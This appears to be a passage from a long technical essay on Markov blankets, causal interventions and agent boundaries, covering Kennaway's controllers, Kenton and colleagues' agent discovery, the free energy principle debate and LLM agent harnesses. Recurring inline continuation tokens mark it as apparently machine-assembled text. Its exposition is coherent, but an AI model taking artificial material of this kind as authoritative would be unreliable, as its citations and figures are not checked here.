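When it is 5 degrees outside, the heater adds 15, and when it is 12, the heater adds 8. Substituting for H gives Y = 20 + N. The weather and the heater therefore correlate perfectly with each other, but neither correlates with the indoor temperature, although both cause it. Someone who didn't know what a heater does might conclude from the records that cold weather makes it burn fuel, but that burning fuel has no effect on the indoor temperature.

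In the causal graph, the Markov blanket of the indoor temperature contains both its parents, the weather and the heater, but in the data the indoor temperature is independent of the two together, so its minimal blanket is empty. Brulé's formula doesn't help, because it needs records of 5-degree days on which the heater added something other than 15, and there are none. But if somebody switches the heater off on such a day, the room cools to about 5 degrees.

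*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a set of classroom exercises, qualifies this lesson. As long as control is imperfect, a statistician who regresses indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and heating will estimate both effects correctly. Suppose the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the noise 1 degree, and the heater's random error 0.1 degrees. The correlation between heating and indoor temperature is only about 0.002 overall, but about 0.1 among days with the same outdoor temperature, which a few hundred readings would reveal. The heater's effect becomes harder to detect as control improves, and a heater ten times more accurate would require about a hundred times as many readings.

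The statistician must also have measured the weather. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows how much can depend on such a measurement. It simulates a controller that doesn't sense the disturbances. The controller's output O changes at a rate proportional to the gap between a target and a controlled variable P, which is the sum of O and a slowly varying random disturbance D. O and P directly influence each other, and D directly influences P. Yet over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation was 0.002 between O and P and 0.043 between D and P, both too small to distinguish from zero in data this smooth. D can influence O only through P, but O and D had a correlation of −0.999.

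In Kennaway's example, P is exactly the sum of O and the disturbance D, so a complete record of D would reveal how the three are related. But when he treated a tenth of D's variance as unmeasured, the correlation between P and the sum of O and the measured part of D fell from 1 to 0.13.

Methods for inferring causal graphs from observational data usually assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. The usual defence is that a violation would require separate influences to cancel exactly, which is very unlikely by chance. Kennaway answers that controllers are designed or have evolved to cancel disturbances, so the cancellation isn't due to chance. The patterns of correlation in his simulations stay the same when the controllers' settings vary. Disturbances too fast for a controller to follow produce different patterns, but those also violate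 faithfulness.

Agents are a hard case for any purely statistical partition because a successful agent often works as a controller. Suppose an AI agent adds servers whenever demand rises, so that a website's pages always load in 0.2 seconds. The loading time would correlate with neither the demand nor the number of servers. A partition based on those correlations could leave out the loading time, even though the agent was keeping it steady.

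Kennaway also describes how to find such a controller by experiment. A researcher pushes on a variable in a way that should clearly move it. If the variable hardly moves, something is probably counteracting the push, and the researcher looks for whatever changed at the same time. A ball in a bowl also resists a push, but it stays slightly displaced while the push lasts, whereas Kennaway's controller brings P all the way back.

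Experiments on controllers can mislead because a controller counteracts weak attempts to set the variable it controls. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, for example, the sensor stays at the same temperature and the rest of the room gets colder. An intervention strong enough to overwhelm the controller shows how it behaves in a state it normally never enters.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

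In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. To test for this, they intervene on the effects of a system's actions and check whether its policy changes. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

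To express this in a graph, they give each ordinary variable a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). Because of ice on the floor, it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

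$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of U is the usual location of the cheese.

Setting X once, by picking up the mouse and dropping it in a square, is an ordinary intervention. An intervention on a mechanism lasts for many rounds, so the mouse can learn about it. If the researchers move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should learn to choose left. If they change the ice so that the mouse usually slips, it should learn to choose the side without the cheese. The researchers therefore draw arrows from the mechanisms of U and X to the mouse's policy. These arrows point the opposite way from the ordinary ones, which go from the choice to the position to the cheese.

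The first of their three algorithms finds all such arrows. For each pair of nodes, it fixes every other node, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow if the distribution of the other changes. It then identifies the arrows that Kenton and colleagues call "terminal", which start from things the agent cares about for their own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese is terminal because the mouse doesn't want the cheese for the sake of something else, and the arrow disappears only if the mouse's choice stops having any effect.

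A second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the ordinary variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism. It is a utility, meaning something an agent tries to make high, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither. The third algorithm does the reverse, turning a diagram with known agents into a graph of mechanisms.

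Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct diagram, but only under demanding assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change of mechanism and never switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. Only a decision's mechanism may have a terminal arrow pointing to it. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form one connected group, separate from those of every other agent. No animal or trained model meets the first assumption perfectly, so outside a simulation the result is better treated as evidence about a proposed diagram than as proof of it.

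The last assumption matters most for boundaries. When a person and a robot share a single utility, the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. For now, the method can't separate an assistant from its user if the two want exactly the same thing.

By this definition, an installed thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because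 the policy no longer adapts.

A language model with fixed weights can still behave differently when told that one of its tools now works differently. Whether the engineer's chatbot passes the test may therefore depend on whether she allows such a message in the experiment. Kenton and colleagues allow experimenters to inform people in ordinary language, so forbidding a similar message to the chatbot would be odd.

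### Finding what an agent can affect

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, use interventions for a narrower and more practical purpose. A program in reinforcement learning may receive a long list of numbers at each moment, only some of which its actions can affect. Liu and colleagues define its "sphere of influence" as the numbers for which some intervention on an action changes the later distribution. Number i belongs to the sphere if, for some action j, some value u and some delay h of at least one step,

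$$P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h} \mid do(a^{(j)}_t = u)\big) \neq P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\big).$$

The definition uses the do-operator because a number can correlate with the actions without being affected by them. If a hidden process drives both, the number may even correlate with the actions more strongly than a number that the actions affect.

Interventional boundary discovery compares two sets of 80 runs, each 200 steps long. In one set, a simple hand-built policy chooses the actions. In the other, every action is random, which cuts any link from a hidden cause to the actions. For each number that the learning program could receive as input, the method measures the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests whether it differs between the two sets. After correcting for the many tests, it keeps the numbers whose average change differs and hides the rest from the program. The experiment takes two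 or three minutes on one processor core.

Liu and colleagues tried this on six standard tasks with simulated bodies, such as a walking figure and an arm that reaches for a target. They added 6, 50 or 100 distractors, which no action affects, to the 5 to 24 numbers that describe each body. Some distractors matched the body's numbers in scale and rhythm, while others drifted during a run. There were 12 combinations of task and distractors. The table gives average scores with 50 distractors. The two observational methods were given the correct count of the body's numbers. One chooses numbers by their mutual information with the actions, and the other uses a predictive model that also takes account of the current state.

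| Task | All numbers | Mutual information | Predictive model | Interventions | Real numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 902 | 129 | 220 | 792 | 785 |
| Cheetah | 113 | 38 | 70 | 479 | 472 |
| Reaching arm | 12 | 12 | 7 | 929 | 925 |
| Cart and pole | 725 | 78 | 161 | 834 | 821 |
| Spinning finger | 365 | 1 | 4 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the interventional method matched the score the program got with only the real numbers in 11 of the 12 settings. The match on the hopper means little, since the program failed that task even with perfect information. On the walker, the program did best with no selection. The observational methods often did worse than no selection, because they discarded numbers that the program needed.

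A further experiment shows why interventions are useful. Liu and colleagues let a hidden process disturb the actions and also drive 12 new distractors. They scored each selection by F1, which is 1 for a perfect selection and falls with both false inclusions and omissions. The hidden process lowered the average score for choosing by mutual information from 0.92 to 0.40, and this method wrongly kept an average of 8.5 of the 12 new distractors. The interventional method scored 0.93 without the hidden process and 0.95 with it.

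A stronger observational method tries to infer which action was taken from the numbers before and after it. On the reaching arm, where it could select only six numbers, it chose four of the six real ones and two distractors, and the program then scored 28 instead of 929. The two missing real numbers may have lowered the score more than the two distractors, which Liu and colleagues blame. In the version with 100 distractors, the interventional method kept every real number and about one distractor on average, and the program still scored 907.

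The interventional method can also miss real effects, because an intervention reveals only the effects that the researcher measures. When Liu and colleagues added variables whose average level depends on the actions but whose step-to-step changes do not, the standard version of the method found almost none of them. A version that also tested the average level found them all.

The method finds the agent's sphere of influence, which can include things outside the agent and may leave out parts of it. In the spinning-finger task, the finger turns an object on a hinge, so the object's motion is within the sphere even though the object isn't part of the finger. The program's fixed settings and the processor that runs it may lie outside the sphere, because no action changes them. The method also considers only the numbers that the program receives, so it can't find any effect of the outside world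 on the program that doesn't show up in those numbers.

To test the causal claim about a blanket, an experimenter would have to hold the supposed blanket fixed, vary the outside and look for a change inside, then vary the inside and look for a change outside. Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm does something close to this when it fixes every variable but two.

### Interventions on chosen variables

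Defenders of the view that blankets belong to the model can reply that interventions, too, are defined on variables that somebody has chosen. Kenton and colleagues agree. In their example, a thermometer's blueprint determines what thermometer the factory makes, which determines whether the readings are correct. A researcher who includes all three variables will find that the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the researcher leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the researcher leaves out the correctness of the readings instead.

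The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In one common reinforcement learning design, a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose. In a detailed model of this design, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the critic tries to predict accurately and the actor tries to get a good rating from the critic. In a coarser model of the same program, they find one agent that tries to get reward. They consider both models accurate.

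Interventions do remove some of the relativity. In the knee-jerk example, the doctor's hammer is in the blanket of the patient's motor command only as a co-parent. Using the hammer doesn't change the command, so an experimenter would not count it as one of the command's sensory states. Interventions therefore provide a reason to exclude co-parents that conditional independence does not.

Interventions don't remove the problem of grain. Tapping the knee tendon with a hammer affects the spinal neurons, but whether the hammer is their nearest cause depends on whether the model includes the nerve signal between them. Adding that variable turns a direct influence into an indirect one, but the tap makes the leg kick in both models. A modeller therefore has much less freedom over what affects what than over where along the chain to draw the boundary.

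The need to intervene also restricts which variables a modeller can use. Kenton and colleagues require that it be fully clear how to measure and set each one. "The temperature of the room" fails that requirement in a house with a thermostat, because a candle beside the sensor and a candle in the far corner both warm part of the room but have different effects on the heating. This gives the modeller a reason other than taste to use a finer description. Even so, many sets of variables can meet the requirement for the same system, as the actor and critic show.

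Whether an event counts as an intervention also depends on the model used to describe it. The engineer's edit to her chatbot's memory counts as one only because her model of the chatbot leaves her out. In a model that included her, the edit would be an ordinary event with its own causes. Somebody must therefore draw a line between the experimenter and the system before the experiment starts, although this line need not be the boundary the experiment is meant to find.

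Suppose the engineer and her colleague both run the two-way test, and neither finds an influence that bypasses the line they have drawn. Both have then established a causal claim, just as persons 4 and 7 in the row passing on a rumour control everything that reaches persons 5 and 6. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not decide between the two lines, even if the program changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects and the database just returns what it has stored. The colleague can still treat the answer that the program and database produce together as a single variable, and that variable adapts too.

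## Does independence at one moment describe a system that runs through time?

Testing a boundary by intervention takes time, because the experimenter changes something outside and then waits to see whether anything changes inside. The alarm network doesn't represent time, since each of its eight variables takes a single value, and the definition of a Markov blanket comes from networks of that kind. The state of a cell or a chatbot changes over time, so anyone applying the definition to one must choose which moments to compare. Researchers have made this choice in three ways, and they call the result a Markov blanket in each case.

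### Three conditions under one name

Let $x_t$ be the state of the inside at time t, $y_t$ the state of the outside and $b_t$ the state of the blanket. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the observer already knows whatever follows the bar.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same-moment | $x_t \perp y_t \mid b_t$ | Given the blanket now, the inside now gives no further information about the outside now |
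| One-step | $x_{t+1} \perp y_t \mid x_t, b_t$ | Given the inside and the blanket now, the outside now doesn't help to predict the next state of the inside |
| Whole-history | $x_{0:T} \perp y_{0:T} \mid b_{0:T}$ | Given everything the blanket ever did, the history of the inside gives no information about the history of the outside |

The one-step condition also has a mirror image, in which the inside doesn't help to predict the next state of the outside.

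Friston's equation for the cell, its fluid and its membrane is the same-moment condition, while Critch's infiltration measures how far a system departs from the one-step condition. The two conditions are easy to confuse because both go by the name "Markov blanket". Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, models an agent and its environment as two systems that affect each other only through ports. He states the one-step condition in both directions and then says that the ports form a Markov blanket, citing both Pearl and Friston, although Friston's equation for the cell is the same-moment condition.

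### A coin that a program reads twice

A small example shows how one condition can hold while another fails. A program has a sensor that reads a hidden fair coin twice. Each reading is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The program stores the first reading in memory. The coin is the outside, the present reading is the blanket, and the memory is the inside.

Suppose the present reading is tails. The chance that the coin shows heads is then 0.2. If the memory holds heads, the two readings cancel and the chance goes back up to 0.5. If the memory holds tails, it falls to

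$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.06.$$

The memory therefore gives information about the coin that the present reading does not, so the same-moment condition fails. The one-step condition holds, because what enters the memory depends only on the reading at the time. The whole-history condition also holds, because someone who knows both readings already knows what is in the memory.

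The program remembers something that the sensor no longer shows, though all its information came through the sensor. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) show that under the same-moment condition, the inside can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the present blanket. The example exceeds this limit, because the memory shares 0.28 bits with the coin but only 0.10 bits with the present reading. Rosas and colleagues credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing this first. They object that the condition rules out old memories that aren't caused by present sensations and don't cause present actions, which any account of minds ought to allow.

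### Two variables that never touch

One might think that the trouble lies in deliberate storage, and that a simpler system would escape it. It doesn't. Take three numbers that change at each step:

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + \text{noise}, \qquad s_{t+1} = y_t + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{t+1} = s_t + \text{noise}.$$

The outside state y drifts over time, and a constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its old value it keeps. The sensor s reads y, and the inside state x reads s. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. Neither x nor y directly affects the other.

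After a long run, the variance of y settles at $V = 1/(1-a^2)$. The present x contains the value that y had two steps ago, while the present s contains the value from one step ago. So x and y have a covariance of $a^2V$, and each has a covariance of $aV$ with s. Removing what s accounts for leaves a covariance of

$$a^2V - \frac{(aV)(aV)}{V+1} = \frac{a^2V}{V+1}.$$

This is zero only when a is zero. Dividing it by the standard deviations of x and y with s held fixed gives the partial correlation, which is the correlation between x and y among cases with the same s. It rises from about 0.08 when a is 0.5 to about 0.27 when a is 0.9, because old readings are more useful when the outside changes slowly, and x still holds an old reading after s has changed.

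If the observer knows both the previous and present values of s, the partial correlation is exactly zero, because x here keeps nothing for longer than one step. If x also kept part of its own old value, the observer would need the whole record of s.

### Why whole histories factorise

The whole-history condition holds for a large class of systems, and the proof is short. Split the blanket b into sensory states s and active states a. Suppose that the next outside and sensory states depend only on the present outside and blanket, that the next inside and active states depend only on the present inside and blanket, and that all the noises are independent. The probability of a complete history is then

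$$p(x_0, y_0, b_0) \prod_t \underbrace{p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t, b_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid y_t, b_t)}_{\text{no } x} \; \underbrace{p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, b_t)\, p(a_{t+1} \mid x_t, b_t)}_{\text{no } y}.$$

If the whole history of the blanket is fixed, every factor after the first involves the outside or the inside, but never both. If the first factor also splits into an outside part and an inside part, the entire expression is a function of the outside's history times a function of the inside's history, so the two histories are conditionally independent given the blanket's history, however many times influence goes around the loop.

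Independence given the blanket's whole history doesn't imply independence given only its present state. An observer who knows only the present state has to average over all the histories that could have led to it. For each history, the joint probability of the internal and external states is the product of their separate probabilities, but an average of such products usually can't be written as a single product.

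The proof depends on the split between sensory and active states. Suppose instead that a single blanket variable is the sum of the inside state, the outside state and some noise, all three drawn anew and independently at each step with a variance of 1. Inside and outside are then correlated once the blanket variable is known, just as motion and electricity were once the alarm was heard, and their partial correlation is −0.5.

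Independence over time also requires the starting states of the inside and outside to be independent, given the starting state of the blanket. If an engineer installs the same random key in a program and in a distant server, and neither ever sends it, the record of their messages can't explain why the keys match. Training can violate this condition for an AI model because it puts information about the world into the model before the record begins.

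The proviso matters even for a system without any such secret. If someone starts recording the three-number system after a long run, with a at 0.9, x and y are already correlated at the first moment. So an observer using the whole-history account still needs the same-moment condition once, at the start. In this system the breach affects only the first state of x, because x does not retain it, but it would persist in a system whose inside had a long memory.

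A few toy systems are enough to show that no one of the three conditions guarantees another:

| System | Same-moment | One-step | Whole-history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that remembers its first reading of the coin | fails | holds | holds |
| The inside copies a fresh outside bit directly at each step, and the blanket does nothing | holds | fails | fails |
| The same, but the blanket also copies each bit at the same time as the inside | holds | fails | holds |
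| Inside and outside both receive the same fresh random bit at each step | fails | holds | fails |

In the direct-copy system, the inside holds the previous outside bit, which is unrelated to the present one. Inside and outside are therefore independent at every moment, although nothing separates them. When the blanket copies the bits too, it is like the chatbot's log file. Its history perfectly screens off the inside from the outside, but the outside still influences the inside without going through the blanket.

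### The dispute over steady states

Friston (2013) took the same-moment condition to follow from the pattern of influences in which inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that neither the pattern nor the condition implies the other. They used linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, in which noise keeps pushing the variables away from zero.

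In one of these systems, there are no direct links between inside and outside, but their partial correlation given the blanket is about 0.15, calculated from the numbers Biehl and colleagues print. In another, the inside and outside act on each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, compared with −0.5 for most of the other links. This small direct influence exactly cancels the dependence that the loop would otherwise produce, so the same-moment condition holds and the blanket exists, even though the causal claim about it is false.

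In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply that, of their critics' observations, "some are correct and none confound the FEP" (the free energy principle). They accept that neither condition implies the other in general. They say the principle applies only to systems that meet both, and admit that early versions didn't make this explicit. They also write that the usual rule of taking parents, children and co-parents can't be applied directly to influences between changing states. This concession matters because Friston used that rule in 2013 to find the blanket around eight particles in his simulated soup.

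Friston and colleagues then look for systems that meet both conditions. Whether a system does depends on the circular motion that Friston's equation adds to the climb towards more probable states. They single out systems in which this motion never links internal or active states to external or sensory ones. It may still link internal states with active ones, as in the rhythms that drive breathing, or external states with sensory ones, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air.

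A stricter version allows no circular motion between the four groups at all. Biehl and colleagues had found a problem with a similar restriction, which turns the system into a chain where the outside touches only the sensory states, these touch the active states, and only the active states touch the inside. The sensory states then can't affect the inside directly, so it is doubtful whether they deserve the name. Friston and colleagues answer that such chains may be everywhere in systems with short-range forces, and give the example of a cell whose surface lies over its internal filaments. A chain is a reasonable picture of a membrane but not of an eye.

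#### How rare the blankets are

How many systems meet both conditions? Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, took up this question for linear systems with weak links. They expanded the remaining dependence between inside and outside in powers of the strength of the links. The first-order term is zero, so a very weakly coupled system has an approximate blanket. The second-order term is

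$$H_{yx} = -\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\left(C_{ys}C_{xs}^{\top} + C_{ya}C_{xa}^{\top}\right).$$

Here ς² is the noise strength, and $C_{ys}$ is how strongly the sensory states act on the outside. The other C terms are defined the same way for their pairs. H is zero exactly when inside and outside are independent given the blanket.

Each term in the formula multiplies a blanket state's effect on the outside by its effect on the inside, so the dependence comes from blanket states that affect both. Suppose one blanket variable s pushes both x and y, which have no other links. Then x and y hold matching traces of earlier values of s that s itself has lost. If both pushes have a strength of 0.2, compared with a decay rate of 1, the partial correlation is only about 0.01, but it rises to 0.2 if they have a strength of 1. A weak-link approximation that seems harmless can therefore fail for a system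 whose parts respond strongly to one another.

Aguilera and colleagues found exceptions. A one-way loop, from outside to sensory to inside to active and back to outside, has a blanket up to second order, and so does a chain with two layers of blanket. Both generally lose their blankets when the links are stronger. Perfectly symmetric links, where each part acts on its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour acts back, preserve the blanket at any strength. But organisms need asymmetry, for instance to let some substances in and keep others out. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the required systems occupy "a very narrow space of parameters". They stress that a blanket can coexist with direct interaction between inside and outside, and compare the difference between interaction and statistical dependence to the difference between the brain's wiring and the correlations in its activity.

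Two shorter works make the same point. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the mistaken intuition to networks without loops or time. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) takes its two examples from standard models of nonequilibrium physics.

Looking only at the present blanket can also mislead, because Friston's argument averages over all the histories that could have led to the blanket's present state. Aguilera and colleagues give an example with two variables, y and b, that spiral in towards zero. When b equals 1, the most likely value of y is about 0.05, and the average rate of change of y is about 1.15. That average points away from zero, although the system as a whole is moving towards it. Friston and others had already weakened their claim, saying that the system behaves like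 an inference only on average. The example also counts against this version, because the average itself can point the wrong way.

#### An exact condition, and a conjecture about large systems

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that blankets needn't follow from missing links, and derive exactly when they do. For a linear system where the inside doesn't act directly on the outside, the same-moment condition holds if and only if

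$$\sum_{i \neq y} Q_{yi}H_{ix} = 0.$$

$Q_{yi}$ measures the circular motion linking the outside, y, to another variable i, and $H_{ix}$ measures the dependence between i and the inside, x, given everything else. In the example where s pushes both sides, s acts on y but y doesn't act back, which produces circular motion between them. The inside also depends on s, so the product $Q_{ys}H_{sx}$ isn't zero and there is no blanket.

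This condition can be applied to large systems. Heins and Da Costa suggest that in a big system with short-range interactions, each variable has circular links to only a few others and depends directly on only a few, so the lists of numbers in the sum are mostly zeros. As the lists grow longer, the chance that two of them have nonzero entries in the same place shrinks towards zero, and the sum vanishes.

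The arithmetic is correct. If two lists of 100 entries each have five nonzero entries in random places, the nonzero positions don't overlap 77% of the time. With five nonzero entries in each list of 10,000, they don't overlap 99.75% of the time. However, a blanket needs independence for every pair of internal and external variables. With a million such pairs, a failure rate of 0.25% leaves about 2,500 of them dependent. Short-range interactions also don't place links at random. An internal and an external variable facing each other across a membrane will both have links to the same stretch of it, so overlaps should be most common at the boundary, where they most weaken the case for a blanket. Heins and Da Costa say that the suggestion depends on what one assumes about real systems, and ask for tests on realistic models.

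Heins and Da Costa also examine a broader "sparse coupling conjecture", which holds that in a wide class of systems, two variables are independent given all the others whenever at least one of them doesn't act on the other. They confirm it for the systems that Friston and his co-authors singled out, but their argument assumes a blanket between inside and outside, then derives further independences. For nonlinear systems, they add a locality requirement that the circular motion between two variables must not depend on a third. Without this requirement, the conjecture can fail.

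Ramstead expects nearly all large systems, linear or not, to have "soft" blankets. A "blanket index" measures them, and it is zero for a strict blanket and rises as the system approaches a state where everything acts on everything. If the index tends to fall in large systems, that is a useful result about leakage, but it doesn't establish that the exact equation used in Friston's derivation holds.

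The two sides now agree on more than their tone suggests. The defenders accept that missing links don't guarantee independence at one moment. Aguilera and colleagues accept that the same-moment condition is a fair approximation when links are very weak. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether someone can repair the formal problems, and say that their objections to the original inference argument don't apply to later versions, which they regard as a different theory. The two sides still disagree about how often real organisms come close enough to meeting the condition, and the work so far consists of theorems and toy models.

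### Blankets made of paths

Many defenders have since moved from states to paths, the complete trajectories of a system over some period. Ramstead and colleagues list "path-tracking" as one of three uses of the free energy principle. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) defines a thing by the whole-history condition, which requires its internal paths to be independent of the external ones, given the paths of its boundary.

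They then describe what they think may be the simplest kind of system that guarantees this. In it, inside and outside don't act on each other directly, both may act on the boundary, and the noises are independent. These conditions aren't sufficient. The blanket variable that adds inside to outside is a counterexample. Their next step fixes this by dividing the boundary into sensory and active paths. The starting states must also be independent.

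Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also separate having a blanket from having beliefs. In earlier treatments, every thing was "cognitive" by definition, but they reserve the word for a thing whose most likely internal path, given the blanket's path, encodes the right probabilities for the external path. A stone with a path blanket therefore needn't count as having beliefs.

One commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article makes the same distinction, using the terms "time-synchronous" and "time-unrolled" blankets. Unrolling a loop means drawing a separate node for each variable at each time, so that every arrow points from an earlier moment to a later one. The result is a Bayesian network without cycles, so the d-separation test applies again. In the unrolled drawing of the coin example, the first reading is on the path between the coin and the memory but the second is not, so taking the second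 reading alone as the blanket leaves that path open.

#### Causal blankets

Rosas and colleagues define a "causal blanket", which requires neither a steady state nor a list of sensory and active variables. They start from records of two interacting processes, say an agent and its environment. They group the agent's possible pasts, putting two in the same group if they lead to the same predictions about the environment's next step, whatever the environment's own past. The group that the agent's past belongs to is its active state. Grouping the environment's pasts in the same way, by what they predict about the agent, gives the sensory state. The two states together form the causal blanket.

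In the three-number system, with x as the agent and y and s as its environment, the sensory state is the present value of s, because nothing else in the environment improves a prediction of the next x. The active state is empty because x affects nothing. When a system's four groups of states influence each other in Friston's pattern, the method finds the same sensory and active states that Friston would, provided that every influence the pattern permits is present.

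Every pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling, whereas a static network can have several minimal blankets, as the switch and its lamps had three. But because every pair has a causal blanket, we can't use it to decide where to divide the agent from its environment. Rosas and colleagues assume that somebody has already made that division. They also warn that when some variables are hidden, a causal blanket captures predictive relationships but not necessarily the effects of an intervention.

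They therefore add a measure of how well a given division works. It is

$$I(X_{t+1};\, Y_{t+1} \mid \text{both pasts}),$$

the information that the next states of the two sides share beyond what their pasts explain. If inside and outside receive the same fresh random bit at each step, neither past helps to predict the other side, so the causal blanket is empty. Yet the two sides always match, and the measure is 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the system is a poor candidate for division into an agent and an environment. It can also be a sign of slow sampling. If a program and a server exchange fifty messages between one reading and the next, their states will seem to change together, although every message went through the channel.

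Rosas and colleagues conclude that when the measure is zero at every step, the causal blanket meets the whole-history condition and is a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense. The starting-state proviso applies here too. If both sides have always held the same key, each side's future can be predicted perfectly from that side alone, so the causal blanket is empty and the measure is zero, but the two sides' histories are identical.

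The whole-history condition is the best of the three for a system that remembers, and it is easy to satisfy. Any cut through a loop will meet it as long as influence crosses only through the chosen variables, the noises and starting states are independent, and each blanket variable takes its input from only one side. If the row of ten people passes on a new rumour every day, the complete record of what persons 4 and 7 heard and said is a path blanket around persons 5 and 6. Because a path blanket is a record over time, a system doesn't have one at any given moment. A cell's membrane today holds only part of the record of what has passed through it, and a biologist who wanted to screen off the cell's contents would also need the rest of that record.

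## Is the input-output interface of a trained AI system a Markov blanket?

The engineer's chatbot should be easier to examine than a cell, because people designed it and can list its parts. Suppose she has since turned it into an agent that searches the web, runs code and edits files. The channel that carries text in and out still looks like its natural boundary. Whether that channel is a Markov blanket depends on which variables she counts as inside the agent and when her record of them begins.

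### The network of a deployed agent

*RefactorBench* (2025), a test of how well language models reorganise code, describes a language-model agent as a core model that receives a user's instruction, acts through a set of tools and gets partial observations back. Between the model and the tools is the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tools, stores its memory and repeats its calls. One trip around the loop involves these variables:

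| Variable | What it is | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | the text and feedback used to set the weights | the world before training |
| Weights | the numbers that determine how the model responds | training data |
| Context | all the text the model receives for this call | harness |
| Activations | the values the model computes on the way to a reply | weights, context |
| Output | the text the model produces | activations, a random number |
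| Harness | stored messages, notes and settings | its own earlier state, the last output, user messages, tool results |
| Tools | file system, search engine, code runner | the harness's commands, their own earlier state, the world |
| World | users, other computers, everything else | its own earlier state, the harness's replies, the tools |

The random number is included because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws one at random. Once we unroll the loop in time, we can find the blanket with the usual method. If the inside consists of the weights, the activations and the random number, its outside parents are the training data and the context, its only child is the output, and the output has no other parents outside the set. The blanket is therefore the training data, the context and the output. The engineer's interface includes the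 context and the output but not the training data.

### The case for the interface

She can reply that the training data belongs to the past and that she is asking about the program as it runs now. Her position on that question is strong. The operating system stops other programs from reading or changing the chatbot's memory, and the specification lists every channel through which data may enter. In Smith and Varzi's terms, the line starts as a fiat boundary, drawn in a document, but the isolation makes it a fact about how influence travels in the machine. She can also test the isolation easily because a program, unlike a cell, can be returned to an earlier state. She saves the program's state, changes something outside, replays the same messages from that state with the same random numbers, and checks that the replies are the same.

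The one-step condition should therefore nearly hold. Suppose the program computes its next state exactly from its present state and input, except that stray radiation flips one particular stored bit about once in a billion steps. Given the present state and input, the uncertainty about the next state is then only 0.00000003 bits, and Critch's infiltration can't exceed that.

The model largely satisfies even the same-moment condition, which is hard for systems with memory. The harness normally sends it the whole conversation at every call, so its present input also contains its earlier inputs. For someone who knows the weights, the context determines what the model will compute, apart from rounding, so the activations carry no further information about the user. The harness itself can fail the condition if it keeps notes that it doesn't put in the context. Like the first coin reading that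 a program stored after its sensor had moved on, those notes can hold information that is missing from the present input.

Some recent work builds the interface into its definition of an agent. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, written for engineers who want to build robots on the free energy principle, De Vries (2026) assumes that a robot's sensory and control states together form a Markov blanket. De Vries writes this assumption as the same-moment condition and says that it ensures there is no direct coupling between internal and external states. That doesn't follow, because Biehl and colleagues found a system that meets the condition although its internal and external states act on each other directly. The mistake may do little harm in robot design, because the designer can prevent direct coupling through the robot's wiring instead of relying on the equation.

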